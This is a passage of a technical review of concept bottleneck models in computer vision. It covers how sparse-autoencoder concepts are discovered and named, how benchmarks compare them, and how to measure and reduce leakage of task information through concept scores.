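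Training for accuracy thus determines which phrases LM4CV uses but not how CLIP scores them. Phrases define the concepts in the finished model, and anything a vector captured beyond its phrase is lost. The search can still pick a phrase that doesn't describe the difference between the classes, because CLIP's scores for it happen to separate them. In the same study, random words classified birds as well as GPT-3's phrases once there were enough of them.

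### Naming the units of a sparse autoencoder

*Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) keeps the learned concepts in the finished model. Its method, DN-CBM, trains a sparse autoencoder without labels on CLIP's features for the images in CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web pictures.

For an image with features a, an encoder computes each unit's activation z by multiplying a by a grid of weights and setting negative results to zero. A decoder holds the units' directions and combines them into the reconstruction â. The loss for the image is

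‖â − a‖² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared distance between the reconstruction and the original features. The second is a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the activations. Suppose many images share a pattern of length 2 in feature space, and every unit's direction has length 1. A unit pointing along the pattern can reconstruct it with an activation of 2, for a penalty of 2λ. Two units at right angles to each other, each 45 degrees from the pattern, would need activations of 1.41 each, for a total penalty of 2.83λ. Training therefore favours giving a common pattern its own unit. Rao and colleagues find that units often correspond to something a person would recognise, but note that sparsity does not guarantee this.

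To name the units, they embed the 20,000 most frequent English words with CLIP's text encoder. They name each unit with the word whose embedding is closest in angle to the unit's direction in the decoder. This can work because CLIP learned to place images near their captions. They then fix the units and train a sparse label predictor for each dataset. The same set of units served four datasets, and no class labels influenced what the units respond to.

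DN-CBM reached 79.5% accuracy on ImageNet with CLIP's ViT-B/16 image encoder, compared with 80.2% for a linear classifier on the raw features, 78.9% for LaBo and 75.4% for Label-free CBM. The comparison did not set a common limit on how many concepts each method could use per prediction.

Rao and colleagues tested the names by showing people the images that most strongly activated a unit. They asked whether the images had something in common and, if so, whether the name described it. The autoencoder's units did better on both questions than the individual numbers in CLIP's features. Units whose directions lay far from their assigned words were less consistent, and some had no meaning that people could identify.

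An intervention gives further evidence that the names match their units. In the training photographs of the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds always appear on water and landbirds on land, so a model can learn to classify the background. Rao and colleagues trained a DN-CBM with five concepts per class and then kept only those related to birds. Accuracy on test images, where bird and background vary independently, rose from 82.8% to 89.4%, and for waterbirds on land from 57.5% to 71.3%. Removing the bird concepts instead cut overall accuracy to 60.8%. This pattern would be very unlikely if the names had nothing to do with their units. But the test only requires the names to distinguish birds from scenery, which is much easier than distinguishing a rufous belly from a red one.

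### Repeating the experiment

Byrman, Kasteleyn and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated the work and concluded that its core ideas can be reproduced, but not to the extent originally presented. Many active units did not seem to match their names, so the explanations did not faithfully describe what the model had detected.

The replication did not use exactly the same data. Byrman and colleagues say in the notes to their code that only about 68% of the links to the CC3M images still worked in February 2025, and that they used a tenth of the files in one of the test datasets. The smaller training data may explain some of the difference, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it, since the original user study also found consistent units with inaccurate names.

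They then train the model further to push each unit's direction towards the text embedding of its name. At the strength they chose, the average cosine similarity reached about 0.54, and at a much higher setting it approached 1. The adjusted model's concepts were more interpretable in a user study, though its accuracy fell slightly.

This adjustment changes the unit to fit the word. At the highest setting, each direction would almost match a text embedding, so the concepts would be close to language-defined ones and the autoencoder would only have chosen the words. A builder who raises the setting therefore gets names that fit better but has less freedom to discover concepts.

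### A name as a hypothesis

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the names DN-CBM can assign to concepts in specialist tasks. For a photograph of a great grey shrike, the top concepts were "colors", "kramer", "field", "beige" and "flea", and the model chose the wrong species. For a melanoma, which it classified correctly, the top concept was "magnesium". The paper's own method, M-CBM, identified the shrike from "black mask across eyes", "gray body with white underparts" and "white wingbars on gray wings".

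M-CBM can start from any image classifier trained on the task. It fits a sparse autoencoder to the classifier's features, so the autoencoder's units represent what the classifier learned in order to tell the classes apart. De Santis and colleagues then delete units that are rarely or never active, as long as the classifier still works nearly as well on the reconstructed features. On the bird images, the classifier kept about 98% of its original accuracy when using the reconstructed features, with an average of fewer than eight active units per image.

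GPT-4.1, a model that takes both images and text, names each remaining unit. It receives ten images that activate the unit most strongly, with the responsible regions highlighted, and ten that do not activate it. Half of the inactive images are random and half resemble the active ones. If the active images all show black-winged birds on branches, inactive images of other birds on branches help rule out "branch" as the name. GPT-4.1 may not use class names. M-CBM then merges concepts whose names have nearly identical text embeddings.

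DN-CBM uses the autoencoder's units as its concept layer, but De Santis and colleagues avoid this because a unit's name is only a hypothesis about what the unit does, and is hard to verify. If a unit named "black mask across eyes" also responds to a grey back, its score gives the label predictor information about both features, although the name describes only the mask. The researchers therefore have GPT-4.1 label images for the named concepts and train a new concept layer on those labels.

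Labelling every image would cost too much, so GPT-4.1 labels up to about 1,000 per concept. Half come from the images that activate the original unit most strongly and half from those that do not activate it, again including many lookalikes. Both halves cover a spread of classes so that no concept becomes a stand-in for one class. GPT-4.1 marks the concept as present or absent in grids of 25 images, with a second grid of the unit's top 25 images for reference. The new layer learns from these labels and ignores unlabelled image-concept pairs. The classifier underneath stays frozen, and a sparse label predictor comes last.

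The concepts in the finished layer are defined by language, because GPT-4.1 named each one before the layer learned to predict it. Unlike GPT-3 when it wrote its lists, GPT-4.1 was given examples of what the classifier could detect.

This approach now depends on accurate labels. De Santis and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's labels with human annotations for 293 bird attributes. GPT-4.1 agreed with 69.5% of the annotations when it had the reference images and 65.9% when it had only the name. Showing it one image at a time raised agreement to 74.0%, but doing this for ImageNet would have increased the cost from $370 to $9,250. The human annotations also contain many errors, so GPT-4.1's true accuracy may be higher.

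To test whether misleading reference images would corrupt the labels, they also replaced five of the 25 with pictures of a different attribute. GPT-4.1 then wrongly marked the target concept as present in 23.2% of images showing that other attribute, compared with 19.8% of ordinary negatives, a difference that could be due to chance. The labels thus seem to depend more on the words than on the reference images. If GPT-4.1 misnames a unit, the new layer should learn the concept in the name and lose some of what the unit detected, which is safer for a person who reads only the name.

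### Accuracy at matched sparsity

A model that spreads each prediction over hundreds of concepts can be accurate without being readable, so De Santis and colleagues compare models with the same average number of contributing concepts. For each image and class, they multiply each concept score by its weight, ignore the signs, and count how many of the largest products are needed to reach 95% of the total. They adjust the sparsity of each label predictor until this count averages five over images and classes.

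| Accuracy with five contributing concepts | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier, without concepts | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, with every phrase checked on every image | 69.1% | 64.6% | Too costly to run |
| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| DN-CBM, with CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |

DN-CBM scored 60.2% on ImageNet, far below the 79.5% that Rao and colleagues reported for it with the same type of encoder. That higher accuracy depended on combining many units.

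The table uses a modified VLG-CBM in which the detector checks every phrase on every image. De Santis and colleagues made this change after finding that the original, which has a separate phrase list for each class, kept its accuracy even when random words replaced the phrases. The change explains why the table appears to conflict with the 75.8% that Srivastava and colleagues reported for birds with an average of five weights per class. M-CBM reaches 72.5% under that limit, but its labels don't come from class-specific lists.

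Discovering concepts before naming them may not fully explain M-CBM's lead, because the method also uses a stronger model to label the images. De Santis and colleagues repeated the experiment with the openly available InternVL3.5 instead of GPT-4.1. With five contributing concepts, accuracy was 71.4% on birds and 67.3% on skin lesions, still ahead of the older methods, but on ImageNet it fell to 56.8%, below Label-free CBM. InternVL3.5 gave more generic names, and merging the near-duplicates left 1,768 ImageNet concepts instead of 2,648, so the lead on ImageNet depended on a model that could name good units distinctly.

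M-CBM's concepts were also easier to predict. On the bird test images, a randomly chosen image labelled as having a concept scored higher than one labelled as lacking it 90% of the time, compared with 62% for the modified VLG-CBM. But each method was predicting its own phrases, as labelled by its own annotator. De Santis and colleagues accept that the result shows only that the concepts are learnable and internally consistent, which would also be true of a consistently mislabelled concept.

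### How consistent discovered concepts are

In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) provide measures that need neither concept labels nor names, and apply them to five models they call unsupervised, meaning that no one labelled concepts for training. The units in such models may still have names from the start. For example, each unit of SALF-CBM, introduced in *Show and Tell* (2025), has a designated target concept. DCBM groups similar image segments into concepts. The other three are DN-CBM and two models built on Matryoshka autoencoders, MSAE and the Concept Foundation Model (CFM). Three of the five models share an author with the benchmark.

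A Matryoshka autoencoder reconstructs the features several times, each time with a larger set of units that contains the previous set. The smallest set has to reconstruct them without the other units, which encourages its units to represent broad patterns, and the larger sets add detail. An ordinary sparse autoencoder's training does not encourage this separation between general and specific patterns.

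Semantic coherence measures whether a unit responds to similar things in different images. For each image, an attribution method marks the regions that contributed to the unit's score. DINOv2, a vision network trained without captions, turns those regions into an embedding, and coherence is the average cosine similarity between embeddings from different images. All five models had low coherence, and even lower coherence on two datasets with small object parts. MSAE had the highest average and the widest spread, with units ranging from completely incoherent to highly coherent.

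A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Alshami and colleagues compare two ways of measuring this on the 15 images that activate a unit most. Concept polysemantic entropy, an existing measure, has a vision-language model describe the marked regions in short phrases, and is high when the phrases vary widely. Their own visual polysemanticity score divides each unit's DINOv2 embeddings into two to six clusters and counts the unit as polysemantic if the clusters are clearly separate. A model's score is the share of its units counted as polysemantic.

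The measures rank different models as best. All five models are highly polysemantic by entropy, which places both Matryoshka models among the worst, while the visual score places them at or near the top. Alshami and colleagues think entropy is misleading, partly because it conflicts with user studies from the papers that introduced the models. They also asked 45 people to judge 60 concepts. These ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the visual score and 0.18 with entropy.

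This favours the visual score, but the statistics need care. The benchmark gives a p-value of 0.002 for the weaker correlation and 0.023 for the stronger one. With 60 concepts, a correlation of 0.18 would arise by chance nearly one time in five, so those p-values can't both come from a standard test on 60 concepts. Alshami and colleagues also report no significant difference between the two correlations.

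The visual score has a blind spot of its own. If a unit's 15 regions have nothing in common, their embeddings may form no clear clusters, and the unit then counts as having a single meaning. It therefore makes sense to read the score together with coherence. The benchmark reports both for COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes:

| Model | Units with several visual meanings | Mean coherence |
|---|---|---|
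| CFM (Matryoshka) | 33.1% | 0.267 |
| DCBM | 38.1% | 0.194 |
| MSAE (Matryoshka) | 39.5% | 0.349 |
| DN-CBM | 61.7% | 0.185 |
| SALF-CBM | 65.2% | 0.160 |

DCBM ranks second on polysemanticity but is only slightly more coherent than DN-CBM, which may reflect this blind spot. The fairest comparison is between MSAE and DN-CBM, since both use a ViT-L/14 encoder and 6,144 units. MSAE does better on both measures. The Matryoshka design is harder to judge from CFM, which uses a different encoder and keeps spatial detail that most of the other models discard.

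Alshami and colleagues also removed units in order of their effect on the correct class. Most models lost accuracy sharply after a few deletions, which the researchers interpret as a sign that predictions depend on a small set of concepts. DN-CBM's sharp loss is compatible with its poor accuracy when restricted to five contributing concepts, because a prediction can depend heavily on a few units that are not enough to produce it. DN-CBM has about 615 active units per image, compared with 256 for MSAE and around 90 for CFM.

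### A consistent unit with the wrong name

A unit could score perfectly on all these measures and still have the wrong name, because none of them uses the name. One cause is a word list that lacks the right word. DN-CBM named two units "bridge", one for arch bridges and one for suspension bridges. When Rao and colleagues added the more specific terms to the list, each unit got the right name. When they removed "bridge" instead, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with prominent bridges of those kinds, although the units had not changed. A reader shown "lisbon" would conclude that the model had recognised a city, and might wrongly correct the unit's score for a suspension bridge elsewhere.

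The same problem occurs when the names come from labelled image regions. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) describes a unit that seemed to respond to shops or shop windows. The label set contained neither, so two naming methods gave related labels such as "trader name". The paper proposes letting a person add the missing concept to the set, while an algorithm still chooses the explanation. If the person guesses wrong, the new concept fits the unit's activations less well than the existing ones, and the algorithm rejects it.

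Choosing the nearest word also gives every unit a name, even one with no clear meaning. Rao and colleagues found that names were more accurate when the word's embedding was closer to the unit's direction, so a builder could leave a unit unnamed when no word is close enough. But closeness is an imperfect guide, because a unit learned from images may have no text embedding nearby, whatever words are on the list. *DCBM* (2024) points out that CLIP places images and texts in separate areas of its embedding space, and argues for defining concepts from images alone.

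DN-CBM names each unit from its decoder direction, which represents what the unit contributes to the reconstruction, but the unit's score, which is how strongly it activates on an input, comes from the encoder weights. Training makes the two work together, but nothing forces them to match, so a unit whose direction is well named can also respond to other things.

Naming a unit from its top images removes the need for a word list, but more than one name may still fit. If those images all show a dog on grass, "dog" and "grass" fit equally well. M-CBM also uses similar images on which the unit is inactive, and these help decide between the names if they include dogs elsewhere and grass without dogs. De Santis and colleagues found some unclear names about skin tone among the concepts for moles, probably because GPT-4.1 overinterpreted faint marks left by the highlighting. Top images also reveal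 little about a unit's weaker responses, which are still passed to the label predictor if the unit itself serves as the concept.

### What each order of work fixes and leaves open

| | Fixed before the label predictor learns | Left to check |
|---|---|---|
| Language-defined concepts | The words, and so the meaning a reader will expect | Whether the network can detect the concept, whether the score follows it, and whether the list covers the task |
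| Discovered concepts, named afterwards | A pattern that the network detects | Whether the pattern has one meaning, and whether the name states it |
| Discovered concepts, never named | A pattern that the network detects | Whether people agree on what the examples have in common |
| Discovered concepts, relabelled as in M-CBM | Words based on a pattern that the network detects | Whether the labels are right, and whether the new score follows them |

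A concept defined in words, such as "white belly", gives a person something definite to check. But the image features may not contain the information needed to detect it. If they do not, the model can still learn to produce a score from whatever tends to appear alongside a white belly.

With discovered concepts, the builder knows that the model contains the information and can measure how much of the task the concepts cover before naming them. The autoencoder on the bird classifier, for example, preserved 98% of the classifier's accuracy. A written list can't be checked this way until someone has trained a model on it. Discovery can also turn up ideas that no person would have put on a list. De Santis and colleagues point to work in which researchers extracted concepts that the chess program AlphaZero had learned and taught them to grandmasters.

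Corrections are riskier with discovered concepts, because a person edits a score based on the unit's name, which may not match what the unit passes to the label predictor. Relabelling seems better when users will edit a model's scores, since the final layer at least learns from labels for the words they see. Keeping the original units makes more sense for studying what a network has learned, because replacing a unit with a tidier concept would hide what that unit represents.

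Relabelling does not show what the new layer relies on. De Santis and colleagues say that there is still no systematic way to tell whether a concept bottleneck model has learned a concept as intended or through a spurious correlation. We can inspect their label predictor, but not the step from pixels to concept scores.

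## How training for the answer changes what a concept score carries

Joint training is the most direct way for information about the answer to leak into a concept score, because it also uses the species labels to adjust the concept layer. Freezing the concept layer before training the label predictor prevents that adjustment. But a continuous score can carry more information than whether a concept is present, and experiments since 2021 have found leakage in frozen layers too.

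### Two pushes on the same score

At each step of joint training, the logit for "curved beak" gets one push from its concept label and another from the species label, each in the direction that lowers its own part of the loss. With cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, the pushes are:

from the concept label: λ × (c − p)

from the species label: the sum, over all species, of (y − q) × w

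Here p is the concept score as a probability, and c is the concept's label, 1 or 0. For each species, q is the model's predicted probability, y is 1 for the correct species and 0 for the rest, and w is the label predictor's weight for "curved beak".

Suppose a photograph shows a curved beak, the model's score for "curved beak" is 0.95, and λ is 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues chose for their joint bird model. The concept label pushes the logit up by 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. Suppose also that the model cannot yet tell two curved-beaked species apart and gives each a probability of 0.5, and that "curved beak" has a weight of 1.0 for the first species and 0.4 for the second. If the photograph shows the first species, the species label pushes the logit up by 0.5 × 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. If it shows the second, the species label pushes the logit down by 0.3, which is 600 times as much as the concept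 label pushes it up.

As the score falls, the opposing gradient from the concept label on the score's logit grows, but it never exceeds 0.01. The scores for the two species move apart until the label predictor can separate them, and then the gradient from the species label fades. A beak score of 0.7 instead of 0.95 adds only about 0.003 to the joint loss, and both scores count as "present".

Several concept scores can also encode the label together. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives an example in which a network scores "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and "tail" slightly above "fur" for dogs. Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, so the true concepts cannot distinguish them, but the label predictor can do so by comparing the two scores.

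### A beak score that identifies the species

Take four equally likely species, two of them with curved beaks, and suppose that training has produced these scores:

| Species | Curved beak | Score | Score after thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0.1 | No |
| B | No | 0.3 | No |
| C | Yes | 0.7 | Yes |
| D | Yes | 0.9 | Yes |

Thresholding at 0.5 always gives the right concept, so concept accuracy is 100%. But each score belongs to only one species. Identifying one of four equally likely species takes 2 bits of information. The true concept provides 1 bit by ruling out half of the species, while the score provides both bits. The extra bit is leakage, which is 0.5 as a share of the 2 bits required. A thresholded score carries 1 bit, the same as the true concept, so its leakage is 0. But a model that receives only the thresholded score can only guess between two species, so its task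 accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

A linear label predictor is enough to use the extra bit. If s is the score, it could compute totals of 0 for A, s − 0.2 for B, 2s − 0.7 for C and 3s − 1.5 for D, and the right species would always have the highest total. In those weights, "curved beak" counts in favour of B, even though B has a straight beak. Interventions can also introduce errors. Suppose a person looks at a bird of species C, confirms that its beak is curved, and raises the score from 0.7 to 1. The totals for C and D become 1.3 and 1.5, so the prediction changes from C, which was correct, to D.

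### Leakage from a frozen concept layer

Early in 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues traced the extra information to joint training and suggested training the concept layer without the answer. Later that year, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues tested that approach on handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, which made every concept label "no". The labels therefore held no information about the answer, and a classifier using them could only guess, with 50% accuracy.

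They trained the concept layer on those labels alone, froze it, and trained a label predictor on its scores, which reached 69% accuracy. The concept layer had learned to give low scores, but how low depended on how far an image was from its boundary for 4s or 5s. The "is a 4" score correlated at −0.72 with the main direction in which the images vary, and an image's position along that direction alone predicts whether the digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

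Lockhart and colleagues repeated the test with 3s and 4s and got 67.3% accuracy with soft scores and 50.5%, about chance, after thresholding. They also built a simpler case with four clusters of points, two on each side of a line. The concept is which side of the line a point is on, and the answer depends on which of the two clusters on that side it belongs to, so the concept alone doesn't help predict the answer. A soft score also reflects distance from the line, and one cluster on each side is nearer the line, so the score can help distinguish the clusters. Accuracy was 85.6% with soft scores and 49.5% with thresholded ones.

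Even meaningless concepts can support an accurate model. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of pixel values, labelled each image by the side it fell on, and used those labels to predict whether the digit shown was odd or even. With one random concept, accuracy was 59.2% when the concept was soft and 55.8% when it was hard. With 100, it was 92.4% and 78.3%. Hard accuracy rises because 100 yes-or-no labels, even arbitrary ones, identify fairly well where an image lies in that space. This information is in the concept labels themselves, so it is not leakage in the sense used here, but it means a builder cannot take a hard model's accuracy as evidence that its concepts are relevant.

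The amount of leakage also depends on engineering choices unrelated to the concepts. On another small dataset, predicting the answer from the true concepts gave 74.5% accuracy. Predicting it from a frozen concept layer gave 95.9% with raw scores and 89.5% when a sigmoid mapped those scores to between 0 and 1. A similar effect may explain why Koh and colleagues' joint bird model lost accuracy but responded better to corrections when they replaced logits with probabilities.

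Concept scores leak far more information when the model is trained jointly and a relevant concept is missing. Mahinpei and colleagues generated points with three independent coordinates and labeled each point by whether at least two were positive. The model's only concept labels were the signs of the first two coordinates. If those signs agree, they settle the answer, and if they differ, the third coordinate decides, so the two true concepts allow at most 75% accuracy. The jointly trained model exceeded 90%. Each of its two scores also predicted the sign of the third coordinate with an AUC of about 0.75, where AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Scores that carried information only about their own concepts would have had an AUC of 0.5.

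### What leakage does to the concepts

Havasi and colleagues measured the effect on the bird dataset and on hospital records in which 22 concepts, such as "severe fever", determine a patient's early warning score. Both datasets have complete concept sets. They measured concept accuracy strictly, as the share of cases in which the model gets every concept right.

| | Patients: all concepts right | Patients: answer right | Birds: all concepts right | Birds: answer right |
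|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, sequential | 38.7% | 47.6% | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 38.7% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The clearest evidence is in the joint rows, where concept predictions get worse as λ falls while the answers stay the same or improve. At λ = 0.01, the bird model almost never gets all 112 concepts right, yet it correctly names the species in 82.1% of photographs.

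Koh and colleagues reported 96.9% concept accuracy for a joint bird model with the same λ, but they scored each concept separately, so this figure still allows an average of three or four wrong concepts per photograph. Their sequential model had a similar accuracy, 96.6%. If the two studies' models are comparable, sequential training concentrates its errors in about half the photographs, while joint training produces a few errors in nearly all of them. That pattern would fit with training on the species label pushing a few scores across the threshold in each photograph.

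The soft and hard bird models are harder to compare because Havasi and colleagues gave the hard models a two-layer label predictor and the soft ones a single linear layer, and trained the hard models for 150 to 200 passes through the data instead of 60. A soft model with independent training got all concepts right in 48.1% of photographs, about 20 points below the hard model. Its concept layer never receives a species label, so leakage cannot explain that gap, but longer training of the hard model might. When Havasi and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with true ones, though, the hard models improved on both datasets, while the soft sequential and joint models soon got worse.

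An autoregressive model predicts concepts one after another, using the image and the concepts already predicted. If it has predicted "fur", it can use that to rule out "scales". A model that predicts the two separately can assign both to the same animal, and a soft model can learn to interpret such contradictions in a way that a hard one cannot. Much of the apparent accuracy loss from hard concepts therefore came from predicting them separately.

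Havasi and colleagues also withheld some concepts and let the hard model learn extra, unnamed yes-or-no units. With this side channel, the model matched the accuracy of the soft joint model, so the extra units seem to supply the information that the soft scores had leaked. They also use the side channel to estimate completeness, which is the information the concepts hold about the answer divided by the information the concepts and the image together hold about it. For the four species with one beak concept, completeness is 1/2.

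### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned the arithmetic of the beak example into two general scores. Concept-task leakage, or CTL, compares the predicted score ĉ for a concept with the true concept c:

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; Y) − I(c; Y)] / H(Y))

I is mutual information, and H(Y) is the entropy of the answer, the number of bits needed to identify it. For the beak score this is (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5. Interconcept leakage, or ICL, measures whether two scores share more information than their true concepts do:

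ICL = max(0, [I(ĉ₁; ĉ₂) − I(c₁; c₂)] / √(H(ĉ₁) × H(ĉ₂)))

Suppose species B and D have white bellies, and a second score correctly encodes belly colour as 0 or 1. Beak shape and belly colour are independent across the four species, so the true concepts share no information. But the beak score identifies the species, and therefore its belly colour, so the two scores share 1 bit of information. The beak score has an entropy of 2 bits and the belly score has an entropy of 1 bit, so the interconcept leakage is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Thresholding the beak score reduces the leakage to 0.

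Parisini and colleagues report that both scores strongly predict how a model behaves under interventions, better than earlier measures do. They also examined concept embedding models, which pass on a list of numbers for each concept instead of a single number. These models leak task information by design, and the researchers also found interconcept leakage in them.

Another family of measures estimates how much information the scores add about the label once the concepts are known, written I(Y; ĉ | c). *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) similarly defines leakage as what soft scores contribute beyond hard ones. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) estimates the quantity by training two classifiers, one on the true concepts and one on the true concepts plus the scores, and comparing their losses.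 On synthetic data with known amounts of leakage, the estimate mostly rose and fell with the leakage. However, some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity, and the results depended on the type of classifier.

Both approaches give 1 extra bit in the beak example, before CTL's division by 2, but they can disagree. Suppose the score named "curved beak" instead indicates whether the belly is white. It then carries 1 bit about the species, as much as the true beak concept, so CTL is 0. The conditional measure is 1 bit, because belly colour adds to the information that beak shape provides. Concept accuracy would also detect the mismatch, since it would be only 50%, so CTL should never be used on its own.

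A model that does not use its concepts can also have a CTL of zero. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of cartoon robot pictures, in which a rule that the experimenter controls links nine yes-or-no body parts to the robot's type. A model could score every body part perfectly but predict the type straight from the pixels. Its scores would hold exactly the same information as the true concepts, so there would be no leakage to measure, even though the concepts contribute nothing to the answer. Changing the scores and checking whether the answer changes would reveal the problem.

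*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* applies two checks that don't require estimating information. The first shuffles the concept labels before training, which should reduce a model's accuracy to chance if it relies on their meaning. The accuracy of hard models fell to chance or close to it on two sets of small photographs, but Label-free CBM stayed almost as accurate as before. The second check gives the label predictor the true value of every concept. This raised the accuracy of the hard models and sharply lowered that of Label-free CBM. Part of the drop may come from a change of scale, because Label-free CBM's predictor was trained on continuous similarity scores and would rarely have received yes-or-no values.

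### Remedies

Thresholding is the simplest remedy, but it discards the model's uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues tried to keep it with dropout, which switches off random units of a network during training. They left dropout on at prediction time, so each run gave a slightly different score, then thresholded the score on every run and averaged the yes-or-no results. On the four clusters, where only leakage could help, accuracy stayed at chance. On a dataset where uncertainty about the concept is a clue to the answer, accuracy was 95.2%, against 51.9% with ordinary thresholding. Averaging the scores without thresholding them brought the leakage back.

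Another approach is to keep soft scores and penalise them for carrying information beyond their own concept. Making the scores uncorrelated is not enough, since Mahinpei and colleagues could still recover one concept from the part of the layer assigned to another after such training. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual concept loss was never meant to exclude other information. It requires only that the concept can be recovered from the score, which could be true even of a score that encoded the whole image.

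Minimal CBMs add an information bottleneck, a penalty on I(z; X | c), which is the information the score z carries about the image X once the concept c is known. With normally distributed noise on the scores, the penalty becomes the squared distance between each score and a fixed target, which is 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. In the beak example, species C and D have logits of 0.85 and 2.2. The penalty pulls both towards 3, and the noise, with a standard deviation of 1, makes any small remaining difference hard to use. The targets also give a person a natural value to enter when correcting a concept, instead of a percentile from the training data.

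The penalty competes with the task loss, so its effect depends on the weight the builder gives it. Even without that competition, the penalty would not push every score to 3 or −3. If a photograph does not show clearly whether a concept is present, the score that minimises the squared distance is an average of 3 and −3, weighted by the probabilities that the concept is present or absent. A species whose beak is often hidden would then tend to get lower beak scores, and the label predictor could use those scores to help identify the species, much as it used the missing 4s and 5s.

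In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) add a measure of leakage to the training loss. Their model, f-CBM, classifies examples that combine an image with text, such as news articles. CTL is hard to use in training when it is computed by sorting scores into bins, because a small change in a score usually leaves it in the same bin and produces no gradient. Moreau and colleagues instead center a small bell curve on each score and add up the curves to estimate the density of scores at any value. They do this for all examples together and for each class separately, then average the logarithm of the ratio between the two estimates.

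For the four species, scores near 0.9 are four times as dense among birds of species D as among all birds, so such a score gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information about the species. If training brings the scores for C and D together, the ratio falls to 2 and the information to 1 bit. The loss takes the difference between the score's information and the true concept's, divides it by H(Y), and squares the result, so it also penalises a score that carries too little information.

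The bell curves blur fine detail. Moreau and colleagues set the width of the curves with a rule that, for 1,000 scores, makes them about a quarter as wide as the spread of the scores. A label predictor with large weights could still use differences too small for the penalty to detect. The penalty also treats each concept separately, but Moreau and colleagues expect interconcept leakage to fall as the penalty falls, because the two rose together in their preliminary tests. Poorly detected concepts also leaked more in those tests.

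They also replace the linear label predictor with a layer that learns a separate curve for each pair of concept and class and adds up the results. A linear predictor may fail to represent a class that is most likely at an intermediate value of some concept, and joint training can then distort the concept score to compensate. A curve removes the need for that distortion, and people can still plot and read it.

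Moreau and colleagues report that, of the methods they compared, f-CBM best balances task accuracy, concept detection and low leakage, and is about as accurate as a model without a bottleneck. However, their reference values are continuous similarities from CLIP and a text-embedding model, and these may already contain information about the class. Low leakage therefore means that a score adds little information about the class beyond the similarity it approximates, and that similarity may itself not match what the concept's name means.

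### The price when concepts are missing

Alshami and colleagues also applied their benchmark to six models trained on concept labels, three of them hard and three soft. Two of the datasets, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, use visible parts of objects as concepts.

| Task accuracy | Hard models | Soft models | Same network without concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |
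| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |

PartImageNet has 40 coarse concepts for 158 classes, and many classes share the same parts, so a classifier given the true concepts reached only about 12% accuracy. The hard models come close to this limit. The soft models exceed it by about 60 percentage points, so most of their accuracy must come from information that the true concept values do not contain. A reader could not tell this from their concept accuracy, which is 98% or 99%. A builder who needs the accuracy may still want that information, and Espinosa Zarlenga defends some leakage as useful.

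On all three datasets, the hard models had almost no concept-task leakage (CTL) and the soft models had more, especially on the two part datasets. Alshami and colleagues suggest that the soft models' high concept accuracy limits how much extra information they encode. That is hard to accept for PartImageNet, given the 60-point gap. Their leakage figure is an average over single concepts, so it can be low even when the scores together leak a lot. Identifying one of 158 equally likely classes takes about 7.3 bits. If each of the 40 scores leaked 0.15 bits with no overlap, the layer would leak 6 bits in total, but the average CTL would be only 0.02.

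Hard models also had higher purity. To calculate purity, Alshami and colleagues measure how well every predicted concept score agrees with each true concept, then subtract the second-best agreement from the best. A large gap means that one score matches the concept much better than any other. All the models had lower purity on the part datasets, which the researchers attribute to the annotations.

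The Minimal CBM, one of the three soft models, had the highest task accuracy on birds, 74%, but its concept accuracy was 72%, well below what always answering "absent" would score. Unsuitable settings or a cut-off that does not fit the penalised scores could produce this result, so the method itself may not be at fault. Still, the result shows that a penalty against leakage does not guarantee accurate concepts.

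Hard models also lose accuracy for reasons other than missing information. On Pascal-Part, their accuracy ranges from 52% to 70% with the same concepts and nearly the same concept accuracy, so some of the loss must come from how each model learns. Alshami and colleagues mention difficulties in optimising hard models, since thresholding blocks the gradients that training depends on.

On the bird dataset, hard concepts barely reduce accuracy, because the voted labels make the concept set complete. Skirzyński and colleagues found that 72 of the 123 papers they surveyed used this dataset. Much of the published evidence that concept bottlenecks can match ordinary networks therefore comes from a dataset on which missing concepts are not a problem.

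## Adding capacity beyond the named concepts, and what corrections then do

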